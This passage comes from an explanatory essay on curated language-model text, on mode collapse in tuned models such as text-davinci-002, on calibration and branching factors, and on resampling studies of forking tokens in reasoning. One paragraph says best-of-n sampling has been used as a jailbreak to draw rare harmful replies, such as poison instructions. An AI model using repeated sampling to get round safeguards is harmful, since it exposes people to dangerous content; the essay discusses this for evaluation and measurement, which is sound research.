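Alexander then asked how it reached this level of self-awareness and answered that in this case it was a "rigged demo". janus had worked with branching stories for a long time and chosen a favorite, and Alexander had picked that story as the closest case he knew of and quoted the best parts. Even a complete Loom tree would record only part of this selection, because janus and Alexander chose the story and the excerpts outside the program.

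Early choices also affect all the later text in a branch. Suppose 1% of continuations hint that the characters are in a generated text. Someone who looks for such hints and draws 100 continuations will probably find one. Once that hint is in the prompt, the model is more likely to continue with a story about a simulated world and to produce further hints, even if the person stops selecting for them. Ten later hints in the same branch are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence.

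Alexander also described how such stories can start without deliberate steering. According to janus, this happened most often after the model made a mistake, such as giving a character in a Victorian story a cell phone. The model then continued as if a person had included the phone on purpose, and explained it with a dream or a simulation. Alexander called each step predictable and "non-spooky". This makes it plausible that some uncurated stories go the same way, but neither he nor janus said how often.

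One reader of the post wished the story had come with a count of the branches considered and of the times janus kept only the first sentence of a longer continuation. The reader compared this to the correction scientists make when they test many hypotheses and report the one that worked. Another reader replied that janus usually reported bits of selection, and guessed that this story was older than the code that calculated them.

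A third reader objected that counting bits along the published branch leaves out any searching in branches that the person later abandoned. If someone finds a good passage after 4 bits of selection, tries hundreds of alternatives and then publishes the first passage, the count is still 4 bits. The objection is correct, but its importance depends on the length of the branch. Picking the favorite of 100 finished stories adds at most 6.6 bits, which would more than double a count of 4 but makes little difference to a story that already has 40.

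The count can mislead more seriously when the person keeps generating until something is good enough. janus has described working this way, generating anywhere from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations at a fork. If the person would reject nine passages in ten, this rule makes each acceptable passage ten times as likely to end up in the text, a shift of 3.3 bits. But if the first passage is acceptable, the record shows one continuation generated and one kept, which counts as zero bits, so a reader needs to know the rule as well as the count.

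### An essay steered toward its editor's ideas

The essay *language ex machina* shows how much of a text's content can come from someone who wrote almost none of it. janus later agreed with a reader that the content was "very much due to me". Most of the ideas were janus's own, or too similar to janus's to be an accident, although janus had never told the model about them. This is plausible because an essay with 100 forks and four options at each would have 200 bits of selection, and janus was choosing with particular concepts in mind. The model may also have learned related ideas from its training data, and readers can't tell from the finished essay how much came from each source.

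Selection improves only the qualities that the chooser checks. janus told readers to trust that everything in the essay was there for a reason, but also warned that most of its links led nowhere. Its quotations are unreliable too. One reader pointed to an invented quotation attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman and said it left him no reason to believe anything else in the essay.

In one passage of the essay, an "(analyst)" feeds significant sentences back into the model and cuts whatever is irrelevant to the narrative. This passage is part of the generated text, though a reader could easily take it for a note on method because it resembles what janus did. It is therefore not evidence of how many sentences anyone cut, which would have to be recorded separately from the essay.

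Readers disagreed sharply about whether the essay meant anything. janus reported that several people had called it among the most profound things they had ever read. The reader who found the false quotation compared it to a Rorschach blot, in which people see what they bring to it. Lawsen, in his Stockfish objection, had raised a similar worry about language-model trees in general. The same worry applies to the Harry Potter story. One reader argued that Harry only repeats what Quirrell has just told him, which requires no awareness of being simulated. Another traced "Dittomancy", the term that sounds most inventive, to the fantasy series *Erfworld*.

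janus replied that readers had to approach this kind of writing with a very receptive attitude. That may help with difficult writing, but it also makes nonsense easier to accept. A fairer test would ask several people, separately, to state what a given paragraph claims, and would mix in paragraphs from branches that janus rejected. Agreement about the chosen paragraphs alone would suggest that the curation had found meaning in the text.

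### Typical output and possible output

A curated branch is very weak evidence of what a model typically writes. *AI Fan Fiction* (2020), a blog post with a hard-boiled detective story about Harry Potter, reports that GPT-3 generated plenty of non-sequiturs but that they were "easy to select out". It concludes that GPT-3 could already write better fiction than most people. The story doesn't support this, because GPT-3 also wrote the non-sequiturs, and a person recognized and removed them. It better supports the narrower claim that GPT-3 and an attentive reader could produce a good pastiche together.

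Selection does not invalidate claims about what a model can generate. If janus made no edits to a passage, the model did generate it, however many others janus threw away. But softmax gives every token some probability, so without a cutoff such as top-p, any text is possible. The amount of selection a text required is more informative. A story that anyone could get by choosing once from four options (2 bits) differs greatly from one that took 40 bits of selection, even if the two are equally good.

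What a model can produce, even rarely, matters more when the concern is misuse. If one reply in 100 contains working instructions for a poison, someone who wants them can keep asking. Beirami and colleagues cite studies that used best-of-n selection as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A researcher who picks the best of 100 replies is selecting as an attacker would, so the result is relevant as long as the researcher reports that it was chosen from 100.

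The blog post *GPT-3* argues that a failed attempt proves only that the prompt didn't work, since another prompt might succeed. By the same reasoning, a curated success shows only that one prompt and one series of choices worked. Neither result gives a success rate, because estimating one requires a set of unfiltered samples.

### Edits and lost attempts

Typing a few words can add more human input than making many choices. The surprisal of the typed words measures how much they add. If a person types "mirror" where the model gave it a probability of 0.1%, the edit adds about 10 bits, as much as five choices among four options. Three typed tokens with a probability of 1% each add about 20 bits. The reader who defended janus's counts suspected that the counts left out inserted text. If so, a branch with "occasional small edits" could contain much more human input than its figure includes.

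The person also makes a choice when they cut a continuation short. If each of four continuations has three sentences and the person can stop after any sentence, there are 12 options, and recording which one they kept takes 3.6 bits, compared with 2 bits when only whole continuations can be kept.

Loom keeps sibling branches, but it can't record prompts that someone tried in another window before opening the tree. Reporting only the best of ten such prompts adds at most 3.3 bits to the selection.

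### What to record

An investigator who publishes one branch of the nurse's story could attach a record like this (the entries are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B base, with the exact file name and compression |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no top-p or top-k, 20 tokens per node |
| Prompt | Full text, hidden memory and the point where generated text begins; two earlier prompts abandoned |
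| Generated | 80 continuations at the 20 forks on this branch, 212 elsewhere in the tree |
| Kept | One at each fork, 40 bits in total; always four draws, keeping the one in which the nurse seemed most honest |
| Edits | One: "grams" replaced "milligrams", surprisal 7 bits |
| Excerpt | Paragraphs 3 to 5 of 12 |

Marking where the prompt ends can help readers avoid mistaking it for the model's output. One of Alexander's readers opened the Harry Potter story, marveled that an AI could have written it, and then realized that the passage was the human-written prompt.

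The model, settings and prompt would affect the output even if the person at the interface selected nothing. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, examined studies that measure social bias from the text a model generates from a set of prompts. They found that different prompt sets, metrics and sampling settings can lead to contradictory conclusions about bias, and recommended that researchers report more of these details.

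Publishing the whole Loom file is better than publishing a summary, because readers can then count the alternatives at each fork and judge the rejected passages. janus's largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages and its longest branch to about 300, so someone who read only that branch would see about 3% of the text. Few people would read the rest, but a program could draw random branches from it for comparison. Those branches would still include only passages the person had chosen to extend, so the investigator should also publish a batch of complete stories generated from the same prompt without anyone selecting passages.

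Several people could test how much of a theme comes from the curator by each developing a branch from the same prompt, with the same model and settings, without seeing the others' work. If they all end up with characters who suspect they are fictional, the prompt and the model probably favor that theme. If only the person who hoped to find such characters gets them, the theme probably came from that person's choices.

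## Comparing base and tuned models: the mode collapse observations

Giving two models the same prompt and comparing whole sets of continuations avoids some of the problems of a hand-picked branch. janus, then working at Conjecture, did this in the November 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned model that OpenAI offered through the same API. It uses colored text, lists of top tokens, groups of sibling continuations and block multiverse plots, and is probably the fullest worked example of what these displays can do. janus still chose the prompts, and that choice was later disputed.

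The term mode collapse comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of generator that can get stuck producing a few kinds of output. janus applied it to tuned language models that put most of their probability on a few stereotyped continuations.

### "Are bugs real?"

janus first gave both models the question "Are bugs real?", generated several continuations from each, and colored the tokens by probability. Even at temperature 1, the continuations from the tuned model, text-davinci-002, were nearly interchangeable, saying that the question has no one answer and that it is up to the individual to decide. Most of their tokens were green, and many had probabilities above 99%. The continuations from the base model, davinci, varied widely. text-davinci-002 responded to "Are AIs real?" with almost the same template.

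janus also drew block multiverse plots for a similar prompt. Once text-davinci-002 had begun with a line break, it had a more than 50% chance of going on through further line breaks to "There is no". That is a run of five tokens, so their probabilities must average above 87%. In davinci's plot, the probability split up much sooner.

At first janus suspected that the tuned model had learned a tactful reply to controversial questions and was applying it to bugs. A second prompt began a story narrated by the attorney hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA, written as a "greentext", a kind of short anecdote from the web forum 4chan. text-davinci-002 kept ending the story early, with the narrator leaving. Branching from a slightly later point led to much the same ending, in which a Google employee was usually "disappointed" or "relieved". This made janus's first explanation less likely, because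 OpenAI's training examples probably included few stories like this one.

### Random integers and a fair die

Random numbers make a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. janus's prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and ended just before the number, so the next-token probabilities gave the probability of each possible answer. Ian McKenzie, a collaborator, plotted these probabilities for every integer in the range.

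| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Random integer, as a question and answer | Fairly even, slightly higher for 42 | Much higher for 97 than for any other number |
| Result of a fair die | More even | Highest number strongly favored |
| Output of a Python interpreter | Less even than the tuned model | Fairly even |

An even distribution would give each of the 101 integers a probability of just under 1%. Across a range of prompts, text-davinci-002 gave its top number a probability between about 10% and 70%, and that number was usually 97, 33 or 42. Slight rewording seldom changed the top number, but an entirely different prompt often did.

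The first prompt has a flaw, which janus noticed. People asked for a random number tend to say whatever comes to mind, so an uneven distribution might accurately predict human answers. The die prompts avoid this problem because the speaker only reports what a fair die showed. A commenter who looked at a six-sided version found that text-davinci-002 gave 6 a probability of more than 73%, compared with 16.7% for a fair die.

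The Python result shows that the tuned model could still produce an even distribution. Whether it did so depended on the format, and the same code worked much less well inside a chat.

Scott Alexander reported a related case in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. For one prompt, the display showed a 36% probability for 63, but he found that the tuned model almost always chose it, and usually chose 66 when it didn't. He gave no count, so this may have been chance. Ten draws at 36% produce six or more 63s about 11% of the time. Alternatively, the software may have been sampling at a temperature below 1 while the display showed the unadjusted probabilities. Sampling a few dozen answers and counting them would have distinguished between these explanations.

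### Why raising the temperature did not restore variety

Alexander remarked that the tuned model seemed "colder" than older versions at the same temperature. If tuning did nothing except lower the effective temperature, each probability p in the base model would become proportional to pᵏ in the tuned model, for some k above 1, and sampling from the tuned model at temperature k would recover the base model's distribution exactly.

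The random-number results count against this account. Under it, the two models should have ranked the integers identically, because raising every probability to the same power doesn't change their order. janus found that the rankings appeared uncorrelated, except that 42 often had a relatively high probability in both. davinci was probably not the base model for text-davinci-002. A later base model, code-davinci-002, was more likely, but its number predictions were similar to davinci's and also appeared uncorrelated with the tuned model's.

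janus then tested the account directly by raising the temperature for the question about bugs. At 1.4 the continuations hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense, but until the first nonsensical token they still followed the template about there being no universal answer.

A cooled base model could not behave like this. At any temperature below k, its text would be more orderly than the base model's, and at k the two would be the same. Nonsense would become common only above k, after the variety had returned. An invented example shows what janus probably ran into. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share nearly all the rest, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.001%.

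| Temperature | Template token | Ten sensible alternatives | 50,000 nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 60.2% | 16.0% | 23.8% |

At temperature 1.4, the template still dominates. At 1.9, the nonsensical tokens are together more likely than the sensible alternatives because there are so many of them. If the tuned model were a base model cooled by a factor of 1.9, the last row would be the base model's own distribution, and the base model would write nonsense at about one position in four, which davinci did not do.

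Removing the most probable tokens and rescaling the others wouldn't work as a general remedy either, because a program would need a way to tell when high certainty is justified, as it is for the second half of a word. One commenter still thought that something close to cooling accounted for much of the effect, since tuning trains a model to stick to its safest answer. The two views are compatible if cooling is part of what tuning does.

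### Edits that returned to the same ending

Lowering the sampling temperature would also not necessarily make a model return to the same text after someone changed it. janus used the term "attractors" for endings that a model returns to despite such changes. The term comes from dynamical systems, where it means a state that many different starting points lead to.

To test for them, janus generated a continuation at temperature 0 for a variation of the bug question, edited it partway through and regenerated the rest. The original said that there was no one answer "since there", and janus replaced "there" with "bugs". The new text fit the change, then ended with almost the same sentence about each individual deciding. A bolder edit said that some people thought bugs were real because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance", and this time the last sentence matched the original word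 for word. After several more edits, one continuation departed from the template and suggested that bugs probably are real, though its tokens were still green.

janus had found no such attractors in davinci, even at low temperatures. The post shows only a handful of edits, though, and doesn't apply the same ones to both models. A firmer test would fix a list of edits in advance, make each of them in text from both models and count how often the original ending returned.

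The post's most extreme example of an attractor is a second-hand account. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a model that the company had trained too hard to produce text with positive sentiment. Whatever story it was given, it ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot led there smoothly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began another about a wedding.

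Attractors can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Riley Goodside had posted GPT-3's attempts to describe the shapes of letters, which were mostly the same rectangles and lines in different combinations. janus suspected the model was text-davinci-002 and gave it a prompt whose examples described each letter differently. Its descriptions were then fairly accurate.

### The correction about training

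The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. janus later heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus apologized for spreading the error and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post mentioned RLHF.

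OpenAI soon described the method, which it called FeedME. It was supervised training on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that those outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If some of the earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have acquired their tendencies through training on their outputs, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

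The observations remained valid after the correction because they didn't depend on how OpenAI had trained the model. The displays showed that text-davinci-002 gave 97 far too much probability, but RLHF, imitation of an RLHF model, or training on a narrow set of written examples could each have produced the same green text. janus had taken the extreme confidence as evidence for RLHF, which was reasonable, since reinforcement learning often reduces variety. To find the cause, a researcher needs models that started from the same base and differ in one stage of training.

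### Readers check the claims

A commenter looked up the probabilities that text-davinci-002 gave for the bare question "Are bugs real?".

| First word or part of a word | Probability | What usually followed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38.46% | "Yes, bugs are real" |
| There | 35.53% | A version of "There is no simple answer" |
| B | 12% | "Bugs are real" |

The model gave a plain yes about half the time at temperature 1, and always at temperature 0. Another reader reproduced the figures and said the post had led them to expect the evasive answer about 90% of the time. Asking for a clear and concise answer raised the share of straightforward replies above 95%.

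These figures are consistent with the large amount of green text. The three openings alone contribute 1.4 bits of entropy, so the start of the response was quite unpredictable, and the text became nearly predictable only after that. A single colored continuation shows mostly the predictable part, so a reader can easily miss the fork at the start, which is clearly visible in a block multiverse plot.

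OpenAI released text-davinci-003 soon afterward and said it had used RLHF this time. When a commenter repeated the random-integer test, the new model's distribution looked much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. The die test no longer worked, because text-davinci-003 gave almost no probability to any number from 1 to 6 and predicted a blank or an "X" instead.

A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the entropy of answers from code-davinci-002 (base), text-davinci-002 (supervised tuning) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, two of them from janus's post, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

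The post also reports continuations of the greentext from davinci at temperature 0.3. In six of the first ten, somebody left, as in janus's story, and three of the other four got stuck repeating themselves. The early departure was therefore not unique to tuned models. This result weakens janus's statement that the base model had no such attractors at low temperatures, though it does not apply to the bug template.

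The suggested explanation is a penalty that developers commonly use in RLHF to keep the model close to the one it started from. Training then aims for the highest value of

average reward − β D(q ‖ p)

where p is the starting model's distribution, q is the tuned model's, D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward for text y. With a large β, the tuned model stays close to the original and keeps most of its entropy. Ordinary supervised training usually has no such penalty. In a reply, however, the post's author mentioned that Anthropic had found the penalty might not matter at all, so this explanation is only a candidate.

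gwern was not persuaded. In his experience, text-davinci-003 was far narrower than text-davinci-002: he spent hours asking both for Japanese waka verse and got nothing usable from the newer one. He also questioned the measurement. The entropy of the next token can stay high while every text ends up in the same place, as when a grandmaster has many good moves against a weak player and all of them win. The model that was fixated on wedding parties might have had quite ordinary entropy at each token. gwern suggested measuring longer passages, or comparing their meanings with embeddings, numerical representations that place similar texts close together. The post's author had already tried embeddings and given up, because they put similar texts far apart.

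Both sides had a point. The entropy test is good evidence that RLHF doesn't always collapse a one-token answer, but it is weak evidence against gwern's complaint that a hundred poems will sound alike.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A base model is trained to match how often each token follows a given text, so when it gives 63 a probability of 36%, the number can be read as roughly its credence, or degree of belief, that 63 comes next. Whether this reading is accurate depends on the model's calibration, which researchers measure by grouping its answers by the probability it gave them and checking what fraction of each group was correct.

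*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Where GPT-4 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, at a similar level of confidence, was right only 55% of the time. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

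Here b is a group, n_b is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. The group in the example would contribute a gap of 3 percentage points for GPT-4 and about 41 for GPT-3.5, each weighted by the group's share of the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before tuning and less well calibrated afterward. This is better evidence about the effects of tuning than a comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002, because the tuned GPT-4 was built from the same base model it was compared with. But the tuning involved several steps, and the result doesn't show which of them worsened calibration.

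*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separated two of these steps by comparing the base model Mistral-7B with two tuned versions. One had supervised training only. The other also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised-only versions were better calibrated. The paper counts answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, which avoids splitting one meaning between several tokens. Base models did well on this measure even with a billion parameters or fewer, as long as they answered without writing out their reasoning first.

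The paper's explanation rests on what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that, for questions of a certain type, "Yes" is right 80% of the time. The loss used to train base models is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. If q is the probability of "Yes", the average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.8. A loss with this property is called proper, because the model does best by giving the true frequency. Now suppose that the model instead earns one point whenever its answer is right. Its average score is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is to answer "Yes" every time.

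The penalty in RLHF reduces this but doesn't eliminate it. With β at 0.2, the formula for the best q multiplies the odds of "Yes" by e³, or about 20, from 4:1 to about 80:1. This raises q from 80% to nearly 99%.

A model trained this way can be working as intended. One commenter on janus's post pointed out that if a model is 80% sure of something, its developers want it to answer "Probably" every time, not "Yes" in four replies out of five and "No" in the fifth. The model then expresses its uncertainty in words rather than in token probabilities. A high probability on "Probably" measures how likely the model is to give that reply, and the reader has to infer the model's credence from the reply itself. janus had asked whether it still made sense to think of text-davinci-002's outputs as probabilities. They are still the exact chances of sampling each token, but a reader can no longer assume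 that they also represent beliefs about the world.

Tuned models released after GPT-4 have also been poorly calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o. On a set of medical questions, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training and DPO had an error of 25.2%. The paper's method adjusts a tuned model's confidence using a pretrained model as a reference, and it cut the two errors to 7.0% and 5.4%. The method works on the probabilities of a few listed answers. Restoring variety to open-ended text is harder, as janus's temperature test showed.

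### How many ways a text can continue

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing across many models and tasks. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of next tokens to choose from, averaged over a text:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the whole continuation in nats, and N is its length in tokens. At the first token of the letter example, where three tokens are possible, the branching factor is about 2.8.

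They estimated the branching factor from 50 continuations per prompt, mainly with the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a reply the difference could be tenfold, for example 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. Tuning affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

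The sampling settings make the tuned models look somewhat narrower than they are. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the top token wherever its probability is 90% or more, so those positions count as having no alternatives. A branching factor near 1 is therefore compatible with a 5% chance that a reply opens differently, which could matter when looking for rare harmful replies.

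Because some developers now publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, Yang and colleagues could also use a story-writing task to take up the question that janus had been unable to settle. In one public series, supervised training lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Adding either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, lowered it further to about 2.17. A version of DPO that keeps collecting preferences on the model's newest outputs reduced variety less. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised training also had the larger effect, a drop of 42.3% against 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, a drop of 25.6% against 14.9% for supervised training.

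So supervised training can cause much of the narrowing without any reinforcement learning, which fits what OpenAI later disclosed about text-davinci-002. It isn't always the main cause, and whether it is varies even between two sizes of the same model. Small differences per token compound over a passage. If the averages of 4.05 and 2.17 held for 20 tokens, the base model would have about 260,000 times as many effective continuations as the tuned one.

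A low branching factor should also make sampling settings matter less, because the model has fewer likely continuations to sample from. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions, which the models answered after writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1, no top-p | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
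| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (tuned) | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

The reported effect on tuned models is typically under 10%, but the smaller tuned model lost twice that, so the claim is better supported for the larger one. In both pairs, though, the tuned model was steadier than the base model.

The range of likely continuations also narrows in base models as a text gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. This complicates the interpretation of janus's edits, because a model normally becomes confident again after a disturbance. Only a return to the same sentence is a sign of an attractor, and the branching factor can't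 detect that return because it counts options regardless of where they lead.

Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly changes how a reply begins. They think an opening such as "Sure" leads into a predictable kind of text that the base model already contained. To test this, they had Llama-3-70B, a base model, write most of a reply, and used a small tuned model to supply a word wherever the base model's uncertainty was high. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor fell. This fits the bug question, where nearly all the uncertainty was in the first word. The test isn't conclusive, because the tuned model supplied words at exactly the most uncertain positions, and replacing the base model's choices there could lower the branching factor by itself.

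### Different words, same answer

Some researchers compare whole replies because token-level measures can miss the sameness that gwern described. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes in 2023, and over 90% of the replies were the same 25 jokes. Also in 2023, Sawicki and colleagues gave GPT models prompts that included 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who is known for not rhyming. Only about a quarter of the poems the models wrote in response departed from regular, rhymed stanzas. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern's website, lists this tendency to avoid unrhymed verse among the stranger side effects of tuning.

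gwern's explanation for the rhymes is that raters can judge them easily, while good free verse is harder to recognize. He also noted that standard RLHF scores each reply in isolation. If one knock-knock joke is slightly better than the rest, nothing discourages the model from telling it to everyone who asks. The same applies to random numbers, since no single answer can be too frequent.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues place part of the cause in the raters themselves. They found that people who judge outputs consistently prefer familiar text to less typical text of equal quality, which they call typicality bias. The RLHF formula shows what this would do. Suppose raters add a bonus of α ln p(y) for text that the starting model already considered likely. Among equally good texts, the best q is then proportional to

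p(y)^(1 + α/β)

which is the same as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, as at temperature 0.5. Typicality bias could therefore explain why tuned models seem colder. It can't by itself explain why text-davinci-002 ranked the integers differently from the base models, so something else must have been at work there too.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each. It can bring out answers that would seldom appear if the prompt asked for one at a time. However, the model writes these probabilities as part of its text, so they may not match the ones a token display would show.

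When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three gave the same one. *Artificial Hivemind*, another paper from 2025, reported that on open-ended questions more generally, a model tends to repeat itself and different models give similar answers.

The random-number test has also become a standard exercise. Hopkins (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers*, reported that language models struggle to produce reasonable distributions. Zhao, Du and Wang, in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 recent models on 15 distributions and found the same problem. They asked for numbers both as 1,000 draws within one reply and as separate requests. Only the separate requests repeat janus's test, because in a long list the model's earlier numbers can influence its later ones. A model could spread its numbers evenly over such a list and still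 start every list with the same number.

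## Automated branching: resampling experiments

janus tested the tuned model's answers about bugs by editing a few words by hand and regenerating the rest. A program can run a similar test at every position in a text. It keeps the text up to a chosen point, generates many new continuations from there, sorts them by outcome and moves on to the next point. If the proportions jump between two neighboring points, the text between them changed the likely outcome. The program counts every continuation, so curation doesn't distort the proportions.

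### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used this method to look for "forking tokens", places where swapping one likely token for another leads to a very different outcome. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Generate one answer, called the base path, and record the most probable tokens at each position.
2. At each position, list up to ten tokens that each have a probability of at least 5%. (Adaptive branching sets its threshold on the tokens' combined probability instead.)
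3. Append each listed token to the text before it and sample 30 continuations.
4. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation.
5. Calculate the share of each answer after each token. Then average these shares, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, to get one outcome distribution per position.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model has to say whether a prescribed dose is safe (answer A) or unsafe (answer B), and its base path begins "The dose is 10".

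| Token after "The dose is" | Probability | Continuations ending in A | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| twice | 0.2 | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| ten | 0.1 | 24 of 30 | 80% |

Replacing "10" with "ten" leaves the share of A at 80%, but replacing it with "twice" cuts the share to 30%. With 30 continuations per token, the 95% confidence interval for this 50-point drop runs from about 28 to 72 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Before the model picks a token, the overall share of A, weighted by each token's probability, is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.70.

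Bigelow and colleagues look for forks in two ways. The first is a change-point test, which measures how far the outcome distribution at each position along the base path has moved from where it began. The test fits straight lines to these distances and checks whether they need a sudden break. It reports a change when at least one break is nine times as probable as none. In the example, the base path takes "10" and the share of A rises only from 70% to 80%, which the test could easily miss. If the base path had taken "twice", the share would have fallen from 70% to 30%.

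Survival analysis also covers the tokens that the base path did not take. It asks whether an alternative would move the outcome distribution by more than a set distance, which for two answers works out at 42 percentage points. "Twice" moves it by 50, so this position has a hazard of 0.2, the probability of "twice". The survival rate is the chance of passing every position without taking such a token. Five positions like this one would reduce it to 0.8⁵, or 33%. (The paper prints the formula as one minus the product of the hazards. This would rise toward 1 over a long text, while the plotted rates fall, so it is probably a misprint.)

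### Names, digits and parentheses

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the tuned model from the Mount Bartle Frere example. Bigelow and colleagues analyzed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Each base path took about a million tokens and cost $2, and the whole study cost around $500.

| Task | Base paths with a detected change | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
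| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, open answer (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% | 0.27 |

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. By the end of the text, the model gave the wrong answer a probability close to 100%.

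Some forks were digits. In a physics question, the result changed when the model began to write an acceleration, with a 54% chance of "9" and a 29% chance of "8". More surprisingly, other forks were opening parentheses. In a problem about electricity use, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start. Many of the clearest forks were tokens with high probabilities, so forks were not simply unlucky draws of improbable tokens.

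The detection rates overstate how often an early word decides the result. In the last-letters task, the distribution often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer, and the test also counts the shift at that point as a change. The actress's name is a more interesting fork because the model wrote it in its first reasoning step.

The survival rates also need caution. In the coin task, the model's answer was usually settled from the start, so few likely tokens could lead to a different answer and the survival rate should be close to 1. The reported mean is 0.20. The published formula weights each continuation by its own probability, but sampling already produces likely continuations more often. The weighting therefore counts probability twice, and one very predictable continuation could outweigh the other 29. That would make the distributions noisier and could create false hazards.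 The change-point test uses the same weights, but the shifts in the examples above are large enough to check by reading the continuations.

### Resampling whole sentences

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so testing every token takes a lot of computation. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, branched between sentences instead. They chose 10 hard mathematics problems that an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, 20 in all, averaging 144 sentences each. At each sentence they generated 100 new continuations, or rollouts, each ending in a final answer.

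Rollouts that start just after a sentence all contain it, while those that start just before it contain whatever the model writes in its place. The difference between their answers measures the sentence's effect. The replacement is often only a paraphrase, so Bogdan and colleagues keep only the rollouts whose replacement has a clearly different meaning, judged by comparing embeddings. They calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. If a sentence raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 80%, the divergence would be 0.58 nats.

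In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits, and each of the other 6s takes four. The model began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which would give 20. The share of correct rollouts fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model planned to convert the number to decimal and then to binary.

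Across the 20 solutions, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that contained a recalled fact or a calculation. The paper also compares resampling with an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. By that method, calculations mattered most and sentence 13 did not stand out. At sentence 13, the model had a good plan but had not yet carried it out, so an immediate answer was still wrong.

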